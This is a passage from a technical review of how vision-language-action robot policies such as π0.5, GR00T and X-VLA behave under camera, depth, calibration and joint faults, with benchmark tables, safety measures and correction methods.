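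A value of 1 means that shifting that view alone moved the command as far in the relevant direction as shifting both views. With the hand less than 6 centimetres from the target, the median for π0.5 with state was 0.87 for the wrist camera and 0.03 for the scene camera. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the values were 0.61 and 0.38. For GR00T, the scene camera's influence stayed below 0.16 at every distance. Near the object, both models rely almost entirely on the wrist view, which would explain why a correct scene image helps so little when the wrist camera fails.

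### What the robot does while it fails

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure the effect of degraded images by task success, not by physical consequences. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety measures to LIBERO and RoboCasa365 and shows that policies rank differently by safety than by success. Suh and colleagues used safety measures of this kind to compare black images with frozen ones.

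| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Unintended contact | A step in which the robot touches an object other than the target; the table doesn't count |
| Object disturbance | An episode in which a movable object other than the target stays more than 2 cm from its first position for six steps in a row |
| Joint-speed violation | An arm joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit |
| Joint-limit proximity | An episode in which the arm's second or seventh joint comes close to the end of its range |
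| Drop | An episode in which both fingers lift the target more than 2 cm, lose contact with it in the air, and it falls more than 5 cm within 0.1 seconds |

These rules are imperfect. Touching the plate where the bowl belongs can count as unintended contact. The drop rule misses objects that slip out slowly, and a robot that never lifts an object can't be counted as dropping one.

The main camera-fault results cover the whole episode, until the task succeeds or time runs out. The experiments on erased image content and on remedies count physical events only in the first 105 steps, a little over five seconds. The same fault gets a lower disturbance rate in the shorter window, so figures from the two can't be compared.

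Over full episodes, π0.5 disturbed another object 5.3% of the time when the wrist camera's images were black and 42.7% of the time when they were frozen. Its success rates were low under both faults, and on their own would make the two seem about equally bad.

When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, each fault did a different kind of harm. The table gives percentages of 150 episodes, measured over the full episode.

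| Policy | Drops, wrist black | Drops, wrist frozen | Speed violations, wrist black | Speed violations, wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with state | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| π0.5 without state | 28.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 30.7 |
| GR00T with state | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| GR00T without state | 42.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 58.7 |

With working cameras, the drop rate was 2.0% or less for every policy. A black wrist image made the two policies without state drop what they were holding. The difference in drops is clear only for those two, since the 95% intervals for the two policies with state include or touch zero. A frozen wrist image made all four policies move a joint too fast in more episodes, and the 95% intervals for that difference all exclude zero.

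A frozen image from just after the grasp still shows the fingers closed around the object, which probably explains why these policies rarely opened the hand. A black image does not show whether the hand is holding anything. A policy with state still receives the finger positions, but one without state has only the scene camera. Suh and colleagues found the same dependence on state when they blacked out both cameras on 200 recorded observations from each phase of the task. The gripper commands from π0.5 stayed near normal with state and shifted substantially without it.

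The speed violations took time to develop. In the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds) after the fault, their rates under black and frozen images differed by less than five percentage points for every policy, and were the same for π0.5. Many of the drops came sooner. For GR00T without state, the gap in drop rates between the two faults was already 17 points in those first 50 steps, compared with 36 over the full episode. A monitor that stopped the arm within two seconds of a freeze might therefore prevent most of the speed violations. Preventing drops would require a quicker response that also kept the hand closed.

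### What joint readings can replace

When a camera failed, the policies with state did better than those without in every comparison in the first table except one. With a frozen wrist image, both GR00T policies failed every time. To find out what the state was replacing, Suh and colleagues removed the robot or the objects from one camera's rendered view, leaving the physical simulation and the other view unchanged. The table below gives success rates over 150 episodes, with the removal in place from the start.

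| Missing from the picture | π0.5 with state | π0.5 without | GR00T with state | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene view: nothing (control) | 95.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Scene view: arm and palm | 63.3 | 18.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Scene view: objects | 42.0 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| Wrist view: visible parts of the robot | 49.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| Wrist view: objects | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

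State (joint and finger readings) made up for much of the loss when the robot disappeared from the picture, which makes sense because these readings contain roughly what a picture of the arm shows. State also kept the arm in a safer posture. Over the first 105 steps, with the arm and palm missing from the scene view, π0.5 came close to a joint limit in 42.7% of episodes without state and 8.0% with it.

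State could not make up for objects missing from the wrist view, because joint readings don't give the position of a bowl. The policies failed even though the scene camera still showed the bowl. State still reduced the harm. For π0.5, unintended contact fell from 12.6% to 9.5% of steps and object disturbance fell from 32.7% to 20.0% of episodes, although success stayed at 2.7%.

An image without a robot is as unfamiliar to these networks as a black frame, so the losses in the table reflect that unfamiliarity as well as the missing content. Comparing policies with and without state is more reliable because both received the same unfamiliar images, but each policy was trained only once.

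The results for erased objects seem to conflict with those in *LIBERO-VPro*, where π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of episodes on average with the target object masked. This may be because the masks in *LIBERO-VPro* covered as little as a quarter of the object, and some applied during only part of the episode. A mask may also show where the object is, while erasing the object leaves an ordinary picture of an empty spot. The two studies agree about the robot's own image. In *LIBERO-VPro*, hiding the gripper harmed performance more than hiding the target for all six models.

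Erasing the objects from the wrist image hurts performance more than replacing the whole image with black. The next table compares four wrist images for π0.5 with state on one LIBERO suite. Success is measured over the whole episode, and the physical measures cover the first 105 steps. The row for erased objects comes from separate runs, whose control success was also 95.3%.

| Wrist image | Success (%) | Unintended contact (% of steps) | Object disturbance (% of episodes) |
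|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Black | 21.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Objects erased | 2.7 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| Frozen | 0.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 |

With a black wrist image, the robot touched other objects less often than a robot with working sensors did, because it moved less. The erased and frozen images, which look normal but are wrong, caused similar amounts of contact and disturbance, many times more than the black image. When a false image looks like the training data, the policy moves the robot as much as usual but acts on objects that aren't where the image shows them. This explains the odd result at the start of the section better than lost information does.

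### Trials on real arms

Suh and colleagues also trained two π0.5 policies, one with state input and one without, on 100 demonstrations of a WidowX arm putting a black block into a bowl. They ran each policy ten times with working cameras and ten times with each of the four faults. Each fault lasted the whole trial.

The real policy succeeded in nine of ten trials with a black scene camera, whereas π0.5 succeeded in at most 28.9% of simulated episodes under that fault. The 95% interval for ten trials is wide, but even its lower end is about 60%. Several differences could explain the gap. The real policy learned one task instead of dozens, and its actions were absolute joint positions, while LIBERO uses delta actions. A policy that has learned roughly which joint positions lead to the bowl could get near the block without a scene view and finish with the wrist camera. The real trials also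 allowed up to 133 seconds, compared with 11 to 15 in simulation, which left time for repeated attempts.

The physical measures also aren't directly comparable between the simulation and the real arm. For each trial on the real arm, a person recorded whether the robot touched something else or dropped the block, while the simulation counted contact at every step. The real controller also limited the size of each command and kept every joint at least one degree inside its permitted range. Those limits suppress the violent joint movements that made freezing so harmful in simulation, so even if the real arm moved smoothly with a frozen camera, a robot without them might not.

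A second set of real trials gave the opposite result for a black scene camera. *LIBERO-VPro* tested π0.5 on a Franka Research 3 arm, also with ten trials per condition. With working cameras, the policy succeeded every time on both tasks. With a black scene camera, it succeeded in none of the ten pick-and-place trials and in one of the ten trials moving a box from one side to the other. Chance can't explain the difference between nine in ten and one in ten. The two sets of trials used different arms, tasks and training data, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

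The Franka trials also tested a mildly stale image, with the scene view arriving one planning cycle late and the wrist view staying current. Under this delay, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place trials and all ten box-moving trials. On the box task, the delay therefore did π0.5 no measurable harm, while a black scene image nearly always made it fail. In simulation, by contrast, a permanent freeze did more harm than a blackout.

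## Depth errors and miscalibrated cameras

Depth and calibration errors are smaller faults than a black or frozen image. Every sensor still delivers a current reading, but a distance may be off by a centimetre, or a camera may point two degrees away from the direction stored in the robot's software. The harm depends on how the policy turns the reading into a hand position.

### From a distance reading to a hand position

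A policy can take depth as an extra image, with a distance instead of a colour at each pixel, and learn from demonstrations how to move given those distances. It can also take a point cloud, which software makes by turning each pixel's distance into a point in space. A third design reads the distance at only one or two pixels.

NoTVLA, a system that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *NoTVLA*, uses the third design. A fine-tuned vision-language model first picks an anchor, the pixel that marks where the task happens, such as the middle of a block. A depth sensor or a depth-estimating network supplies the distance at that pixel. The model then writes five waypoints, each with image coordinates, a depth, a hand rotation and a gripper setting. Ordinary geometry converts the waypoints into positions in space and joins them with a smooth curve. For a waypoint at pixel (u, v) with depth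 d, the conversion is

$$\mathbf{x}_c=d\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{p}\\1\end{bmatrix}=\mathbf{T}\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{x}_c\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

where **K** holds the lens parameters and **T** the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. The vector **x**_c is the point as measured from the camera, and **p** is the same point in the robot's coordinates.

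Because d multiplies the whole vector, a depth error moves the target along the camera's line of sight. At the centre of the image, an error of 1 cm moves it by 1 cm. If the camera looks straight down, the hand closes 1 cm too high or too low. If it looks down at 45 degrees, the target shifts by 0.7 cm vertically and 0.7 cm horizontally. An error in **T** can move the target further. If the camera is 80 cm from the object, a 2-degree error in the camera's direction moves the target by 2.8 cm.

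In NoTVLA, the anchor's depth affects the waypoints only through the network, which could in principle give less weight to a depth that is inconsistent with the image. The formula therefore doesn't show how much a sensor error would affect the hand's motion.

### Tests with noisy depth

Huang and colleagues added random noise to the anchor depth and ran each of seven tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, 20 times per noise level. In *Bridge Thinking and Acting*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same tasks to test a second stage, the generalizable action expert (GAE), a small network that follows the planned path but adjusts the motion using a point cloud of 512 points. They added the noise to both the path and the point cloud, and compared GAE with sending the path directly to the arm. The table gives success rates in percent, by maximum noise.

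| Task | Direct, 0 cm | 1 cm | 10 cm | 100 cm | GAE, 0 cm | 1 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object to the left | 40 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Place an object to the right | 30 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Place an object on a scale | 65 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 75 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Stack three blocks | 35 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Stack three bowls | 65 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 60 | 35 | 30 |
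| Rank blocks by size | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Rank blocks by colour | 40 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Average | 42 | 30 | 11 | 7 | 57 | 49 | 33 | 21 |

Both papers report the "direct" columns, but these should count as one experiment. The papers share their first two authors, and their direct results at 0, 1 and 10 cm match in all 21 cells, which would almost never happen with separate sets of 20 trials.

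With 1 cm of noise, direct execution fell from 59 successes in 140 trials to 42. Placing an object on a scale fell from 13 successes to 5 and stacking bowls from 13 to 8, which together account for 13 of the 17 lost successes. The other five tasks lost at most one each. With 10 cm of noise, direct execution succeeded only 15 times, and never at stacking blocks or ranking them by size.

The noise-free figures are uncertain, however. In a larger test on the same seven tasks without added noise, NoTVLA averaged 53.7%, up from 42% in the smaller test, and ranked blocks by colour in 76% of trials, up from 40%. The loss from 1 cm of noise could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 24 points.

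Huang and colleagues conclude that small errors lower success without immediately breaking the policy, and that accurate depth is central to their design. Liu and colleagues describe performance with 1 cm of depth noise as close to the noise-free level. They call the system stable from 1 to 10 cm, the range of error they give as typical of consumer depth sensors. Their results don't support this. The table beside the claim repeats the noisy results for direct execution but gives different noise-free results. In that table, bowl-stacking success falls from 80% to 40% at 1 cm. At 10 cm, direct execution keeps a quarter of its successes and GAE keeps a little over half.

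The 1 to 10 cm range also looks pessimistic for a healthy sensor over a table. A stereo depth camera compares two images taken side by side. If its lenses are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object at distance z appears shifted by s = fB/z pixels between them. An error of δs in measuring the shift therefore causes a depth error of roughly

$$\delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{fB}\,\delta s$$

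A stereo camera with lenses 5 cm apart, a focal length of 400 pixels and a matching error of 0.1 pixels has a depth error of about 2.5 mm at 70 cm and 2 cm at 2 metres. On these assumptions, even the 1 cm column is a harsh test for a camera near the table, and an error of 10 cm would mean that something has gone wrong.

Real depth sensors mostly fail in ways these experiments don't simulate. Huang and colleagues list reflective surfaces, blocked views and limited sensor range as problems their system inherits. Liu and colleagues found the depth maps in existing real-robot datasets sparse and incomplete, and used other networks to improve them before training GAE. The noise tests don't include a missing depth value at the anchor pixel, a frozen depth map or a constant offset. They cover only one kind of noise, and they were all run in simulation by overlapping teams, so they provide little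 evidence about how a VLA behaves when its depth sensor fails. The most widely tested VLAs provide no further evidence, because their standard versions don't take depth as input.

GAE's advantage may also depend on the kind of noise. If every pixel gets its own random error, a network that reads 512 points can average much of it away, while an anchor takes the full error of a single pixel. Averaging would not remove a constant offset, which would shift the path and the whole point cloud together. Liu and colleagues also gave GAE an advantage by disturbing the guiding path during its training. On the longer tasks, this raised success from 43% with no disturbance to 60% at the best setting.

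A wrong depth reading can be worse than none. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of NoTVLA that predicts every depth from the picture, without a measured anchor, and it averaged 42.9% on the seven tasks. The full system did better with accurate depth but far worse with 10 cm of depth noise. Bagherieh and colleagues' general-purpose model, by contrast, did almost as well without its depth sensor as with it.

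### Eleven changes to the same robot

There is far more evidence about moved cameras. LIBERO-RIG, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, keeps LIBERO's tasks unchanged but alters the robot's hardware in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 210 altered conditions across the four suites. Nine policies ran 500 episodes in each condition that applied to them, for a total of 881,500 episodes including the unaltered runs. One policy ran only the suite of long tasks, so the averages here cover the other eight.

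Six of the changes alter at least one camera image even if the arm and the objects stay still: changes to the scene camera's direction, position and lens, the wrist camera's mount, the robot's base and the height of the table. Four others leave every image unchanged: rotated commands, commands that are too strong or too weak, a wrong control rate, and noise in the reported hand pose. That noise barely reduced performance on average. Worn or oversized gripper pads fall between the two groups because only close-up wrist images show them.

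Average success was 93.2% on the unaltered robot and fell to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9% over the five levels. These figures look more precise than they are because the huge number of episodes all come from the same 40 tasks. Cui and colleagues account for this and give an interval of 74.2 to 78.9% for the middle level.

The next table covers the camera and calibration changes, with success in percent averaged over the five levels.

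| Policy | Unaltered | Scene camera turned, 2–25° | Scene camera moved, 5–50° | Lens changed | Wrist mount shifted, 1–15° and 2–30 mm | Commands rotated, 2–25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 78.1 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 67.3 |
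| π0 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 82.3 | 96.8 |
| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 35.3 | 21.5 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 50.7 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 | 33.4 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

At the middle level, moving the scene camera did more harm than any other change. Average success was 44.8% with the camera 20 degrees further round the workspace and a fifth closer or farther away. Objects dropping out of view explain little of this, because only 5% of the episodes with altered cameras had an object needed for the task that never appeared in the altered view. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23% of episodes with the camera 35 degrees away, although the necessary objects stayed in view in every episode.

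Even a slight knock to a camera can make a policy fail more often. X-VLA's success rate fell below 80% when the scene camera turned by 5 degrees, while π0.5's stayed above 80% for turns of up to 15 degrees.

The shifted wrist mount harmed π0.5 more than any of the other ten changes, which is consistent with π0.5's dependence on the wrist view in the blackout and freeze tests. All eight policies stayed above 80% with the mount turned by 4 degrees and shifted by 10 mm. At 8 degrees and 20 mm, only Cosmos Policy and NORA stayed above 80%, and NORA doesn't use the wrist camera.

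### What a rotated command does to the hand

To simulate a wrong camera-to-arm calibration, Cui and colleagues rotate each commanded movement about the vertical axis. Rotating a movement of length L by an angle φ leaves its length unchanged but puts its end point

$$e=2L\sin(\varphi/2)$$

away from the intended one. For a command of 10 cm, the miss is 0.35 cm at 2 degrees, 0.87 cm at 5, 1.7 cm at 10 and 4.3 cm at 25.

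OpenVLA-OFT executes eight delta actions between images. If together they move the hand 10 cm in a straight line, a 10-degree rotation error leaves it 1.7 cm off course before the policy gets another image. The policy can then aim again from the new position, but its next commands will be rotated too, and the hand may already have knocked the object or reached a position that the demonstrations never covered.

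With an absolute action, the controller measures the remaining distance to the destination at every step, without waiting for a new image. Suppose it could cover that whole distance in one step. With a 10-degree error, its first attempt at a 10 cm movement would end 1.7 cm from the destination, its second 0.3 cm away, and its third 0.05 cm away. Each attempt multiplies the remaining distance by 2 sin(φ/2), where φ is the error angle, and this factor is less than 1 for any angle below 60 degrees. A real controller covers only part of the distance per step, so it needs more steps, but the hand still closes in on the destination.

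X-VLA uses absolute actions and succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with rotated commands, compared with 97.6% on the unaltered robot. Cui and colleagues say this repeated correction is probably the reason, but note that X-VLA also differs from the other policies in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of absolute actions.

Their test also rotates only X-VLA's movement toward the destination, so the destination itself stays correct. A bad calibration can corrupt the destination too. If an object is 50 cm from the robot's base and the calibration rotates its estimated position by 10 degrees about that base, the destination will be 8.7 cm from the object, and even an accurate controller will move the hand to the wrong place. X-VLA's low scores with a turned or moved scene camera may reflect a similar problem, since an altered image can lead the policy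 to choose a wrong destination.

### Why training on altered images doesn't fix calibration

OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. It scored 16.6 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera was turned and 19.7 points higher when it was moved. It scored a point lower when commands were rotated. It did no better with a shifted wrist mount, because its training had altered the scene camera but not the wrist camera.

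Training on altered views teaches a network that many different pictures can require the same movement. A calibration fault creates the reverse problem, because the same picture now requires a different command than it would on a healthy robot. Applying the opposite rotation to every command can compensate for the fault. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations this way, the replays succeeded about as often as on the unaltered robot. To make this correction itself, a policy would first have to work out the angle by comparing the movement it commanded with the one the arm made, but a policy that receives only current images has no record of either.

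Systems that use the camera's position in their calculations can handle a moved camera if someone measures the new position. In simulation, Liu and colleagues' system averaged 52% on six tasks from its usual viewpoints and 50% from new ones. Its waypoints are relative to the camera, and the software converts them using the current calibration. VersaCamVLA, by Han and colleagues, also depends on calibration because it uses the camera measurements to compute a line of sight for each image patch.

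If a camera's bracket slips and nobody recalibrates the camera, the robot will calculate positions incorrectly. In a NoTVLA-style system with the camera 80 cm from the target, for example, a 2-degree slip causes a 2.8 cm miss.

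## Noisy, frozen or missing joint and hand readings

An error in the reported hand pose may do no harm, even though an equally large error in camera calibration can send the hand centimetres off course. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the hand pose that eight policies received. Average success was 93.1% at the middle noise level, compared with 93.2% without noise. The other ten hardware changes they tested all did more damage at the middle level.

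At the middle noise level, each of the three position coordinates had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the reported hand position was typically 1.6 cm from the real one. The reported orientation was off by about 2 degrees. At the harshest level, the standard deviation was 5 cm per coordinate, so the reported position was typically off by 8 cm, and the orientation was off by about 8 degrees.

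This test mainly represents jitter, although Cui and colleagues also intend it to represent miscalibrated and stale reports. Its errors average to zero, whereas a miscalibrated arm would report a position that is wrong in the same direction every time. The test also leaves the gripper reading correct, so it doesn't show how a policy responds to a false finger position.

### Noise in the report and in the controller

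This noise reached the policy but not the controller. In a follow-up, Cui and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at four noise levels, using OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO suite where it normally succeeds in 97.0% of episodes.

| Position noise | Success with noise in the report (%) | Success with noise in the controller's estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 5 mm | 97.0 | 98.0 |
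| 1 cm | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| 2 cm | 96.0 | 47.0 |

The controller results come from 100 episodes per level. That is enough to show harm at 1 cm, where 89 episodes succeeded (95% interval about 81 to 94%). There is no sign of harm at levels up to 5 mm.

The controller sets the hand's target 20 times a second by adding a delta action to its estimate of the hand's position. If the estimate has a new error at every step, so does the target, and the hand jitters around its intended path. A constant error should do less damage to a delta policy, because it affects both the starting position and the target and largely cancels out. It wouldn't cancel for an absolute action, whose target doesn't depend on the current estimate. The follow-up tested only changing errors on a delta policy.

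Cui and colleagues also corrupted the reported pose completely, with random and frozen readings, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97% of the time. By comparison, the policies that Suh and colleagues tested failed almost every episode when the wrist image froze. OpenVLA-OFT evidently has little need for its reported pose when both cameras are working.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the camera images already show the policy where the arm is. The policy may also not need the arm's position, because a delta policy can respond to a 3 cm gap between the fingers and a bowl by commanding a 3 cm movement, wherever the hand is in the room. A third possibility is that the network never learned to use the state much, since the state is one vector alongside more than 500 from the two cameras. These explanations predict different behavior when a camera fails, but the follow-up kept both cameras working.

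### Which models react to a false report

The next table compares normal success with success at the harshest noise level. It includes LingBot-VA, which predicts video along with its actions and ran only the suite of long tasks.

| Model | State reaches the network? | Normal success (%) | Harshest noise (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | No | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| MolmoAct | No | 84.5 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
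| LingBot-VA | No | 95.0 | 97.2 | +2.2 |
| π0.5 | Disputed | 96.9 | 96.8 | −0.1 |
| OFT-Plus | Yes | 97.0 | 96.1 | −0.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | Yes | 97.3 | 95.8 | −1.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 96.6 | 94.7 | −1.9 |
| π0 | Yes | 91.9 | 87.9 | −4.0 |
| X-VLA | Yes | 97.6 | 77.7 | −19.9 |

Cui and colleagues divide the models into those that never receive the state, those that receive it but barely react, and X-VLA, which clearly uses it. LingBot-VA's score rose by 2.2 points although the noise could not have reached its network, and Cui and colleagues haven't found the cause. They therefore don't interpret differences that small, which leaves only the losses of π0 and X-VLA to explain.

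OpenVLA-OFT's first action in an episode shows how noise affects a single decision. The first images are the same with and without noise, so any change in that action must come from the false pose. The action changed by about 2% of its typical size at the middle noise level and 7% at the harshest. These changes are small enough for the policy to correct using the next images.

The average over eight models includes two that never receive the state and one, π0.5, that may not. Without those three, average success at the middle level is 95.9%, compared with 96.1% normally, so the main finding holds. At the harshest level, leaving them out raises the average loss from 3.5 to 5.6 points, mostly because of X-VLA.

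π0.5 probably belongs with the models that don't use state. The test software sends it an eight-number state, but the model may discard the numbers, which would reconcile Cui and colleagues' description of it with that of Suh and colleagues. There is one small piece of evidence against this. NORA's noisy runs had the same outcome as its normal runs in every episode, as they should if the state has no effect, while π0.5's success rates moved by up to a point. But LingBot-VA's rate moved further without using state, so this evidence is weak.

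### Why X-VLA is more exposed

X-VLA outputs absolute poses, so it has to give the target's position in the robot's own coordinates. Suppose the hand is at **p**, the images show that the object is a displacement **v** away, and the reported position is wrong by **e**. A policy that works out the target from the hand's position will command

$$\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{v}+w\,\mathbf{e}$$

where w is 0 if it takes the hand's position entirely from the images and 1 if it takes it entirely from the report. A delta policy needs only **v**, so it can leave **p** and its error out of the calculation.

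At the highest noise level, **e** is typically 8 cm long. If w were 1, X-VLA would aim about 8 cm to one side of the object each time it planned a movement, and almost every grasp would miss. It still succeeded in 77.7% of episodes, so it probably takes much of the hand's position from the images. Its success rate was about 97% with up to 1 cm of noise and 94% with 2 cm, and most of the drop came between 2 and 5 cm. Success fell most on the long tasks, from 96.6% to 65.6%.

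X-VLA also executes 30 actions before it queries the network again, which takes 1.5 seconds at 20 steps a second. One bad reading can therefore affect much more movement than in OpenVLA-OFT, which queries again after 0.4 seconds. X-VLA is the only absolute-action policy in the benchmark and has the longest interval between queries, so the results can't show how much each contributes. Absolute actions also have an advantage, because X-VLA was the one policy barely affected by rotated commands.

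### A policy that false joint readings can derail

Sawada and Kasahara (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *PredVLA*. Their policy's success rate fell by 49.7 points on one LIBERO suite when a quarter of its joint and gripper readings were false, but by less than five points on each of the three suites they tested when half of its images were false.

PredVLA uses its sensors very differently from an ordinary VLA. It has only 0.68 million trainable parameters and a memory that carries over from step to step. At each step, it predicts what the cameras will show, what the joints and gripper will read, and what action to take. The actual readings never enter the network as inputs. The policy compares them with its predictions over the last 40 steps, or two seconds, and adjusts a set of hidden variables to reduce

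$$E=\sum_t\left[\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_t-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t\rVert^2}{192}+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{q}_t-\hat{\mathbf{q}}_t\rVert^2}{9}+C_t\right]$$

Here **v** summarizes the two camera images in 192 numbers, **q** contains the nine joint and gripper readings, and the hats mark predictions. C_t penalizes moving the hidden variables far from the values the network predicted for them. After ten rounds of adjustment, the network outputs the next action.

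Sawada and Kasahara corrupted the readings used in this comparison by replacing them with readings from an unrelated episode. In other tests, they removed each kind of error from the formula, or switched off the adjustment so that the policy acted without any sensor feedback. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points. Each figure comes from seven separately trained policies, with 1,400 episodes per suite in total.

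| Change | Spatial suite | Goal suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images left out | −3.5 | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Joint and gripper readings left out | −2.8 | −1.4 | −14.2 |
| No sensor feedback | −6.4 | −9.6 | −12.2 |
| A quarter of joint and gripper readings false | −5.7 | −4.4 | −49.7 |

On the object suite, false readings reduced success far more than missing ones. PredVLA normally succeeds in about 90% of episodes. Without any feedback, it still succeeded in 78% by playing out the movement it had learned for the instruction. With a quarter of the joint and gripper readings false, it succeeded in only about 40%. The adjustment fits a single course of events to all the readings, including those from another episode, and this seems to pull the policy away from a movement that would usually have worked.

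PredVLA makes little use of images. Leaving them out lowered its performance by at most five points, so the small effect of false images doesn't show that it handles bad images well.

The comparison between images and joint readings is also uneven. PredVLA takes in a new image every fourth step, so its 40-step window contains 40 sets of joint readings but only ten sets of images. Making a quarter of the joint readings false therefore affects ten sets, while making half of the images false affects five. The formula gives each set about the same weight, so the joint test put twice as many false sets into the sum.

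The result doesn't carry over to ordinary VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT receives only the current state and succeeded as often as usual with a completely corrupted pose, so false readings aren't always harmful. In PredVLA, false readings directly affect the hidden variables behind every action, and the policy has no way to reject a reading that contradicts all the others. The 49.7-point loss appeared on only one of three suites, and Sawada and Kasahara don't establish why. They caution that the test altered the policy's readings but not the physical world.

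### When the joint itself fails

A joint can also fail while its sensor keeps working, so the reported state is correct but the arm can't carry out the command. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint at a time on LIBERO's seven-jointed Panda arm. In other tests they restricted a joint's range or increased its friction. Averaged over the seven joints, locking a joint cut the success rate from 95.8% to 42.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.6% to 48.4% for π0.5.

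The next table gives π0.5's success for each joint, numbered from the base. The last column gives the results for a locked joint when π0.5 is used with J-PARC, a correction method that Jo and colleagues propose.

| Faulty joint | Locked (%) | Friction 300 times normal (%) | Locked, with J-PARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
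| 4 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Average | 48.4 | 55.1 | 55.2 |

Joint 1 produces most of the arm's vertical movement, so many of the tasks are physically impossible without it. Jo and colleagues argue that impossibility can't explain all the failures, because a stiff joint can still reach every position, yet the success rate falls. The table weakens that argument for the highest friction, where the success rate for joints 3 to 6 is within about two points of the rate with the joint locked. This suggests that those joints hardly moved under heavy friction either.

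A separate test gives better evidence that the policies also contribute to the failures. Jo and colleagues ran the policy with a locked joint for a set number of steps, then released the joint and let the policy finish. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. The fault had moved the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover, even with the joint working again.

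Knowing which joint has failed doesn't solve the problem by itself. Jo and colleagues tried a standard method that recalculates the joint movements to bring the hand as close as possible to each commanded pose, and they specified which joint was locked. With this method, π0.5's average success was 46.8%, slightly lower than without it. Small errors remained after each step and still added up over the episode.

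J-PARC instead learns to bring the hand back toward the path that a healthy arm would have taken. For training, Jo and colleagues ran each task from the same starting position with and without a locked joint. The target correction was zero where the faulty arm stayed close to the healthy path, and a movement toward the next point on that path where it strayed. When the robot is running, one small network estimates the fault from recent joint movements and a second adjusts the position part of each command, without any change to the VLA.

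With a locked joint, J-PARC raised average success by 4.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 6.8 for π0.5. It also raised success by about four points for each model at the highest friction, although locked joints were the only fault in its training. With a healthy arm, success changed by less than half a point. On a real WidowX arm with joint 4 or 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial of a bowl-moving task without J-PARC and succeeded in most trials with it. The real-arm test covered only this task, and training J-PARC required reference runs of the task with a healthy arm.

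J-PARC depends on correct joint readings, so it is vulnerable to the sensor faults described earlier. If the sensor on joint 4 freezes while the joint keeps moving, the reported angle stays constant, just as it would if the joint had locked. J-PARC would probably then correct for a joint fault that doesn't exist. Camera images of the arm could show whether the joint was still moving, but J-PARC's correction networks don't receive images.

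### When the cameras don't show the arm

OpenVLA-OFT did not need a correct pose while both cameras worked. Suh and colleagues' experiments with erased images suggest how much that depends on seeing the robot. When they erased all of the robot except the gripper's palm from the scene view, π0.5 without state input still succeeded in 75.3% of episodes. With the arm and palm erased but the fingers visible, it succeeded in 18.7%. In the wrist view, the fingers mattered most. Erasing them cut success without state input to 25.3% for π0.5 and 12.7% for GR00T.

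Correct joint readings can partly make up for a missing view of the arm, and they also helped on the real WidowX arm. With these readings, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera was black and five of ten when it was frozen. Without them, it failed all 20 trials.

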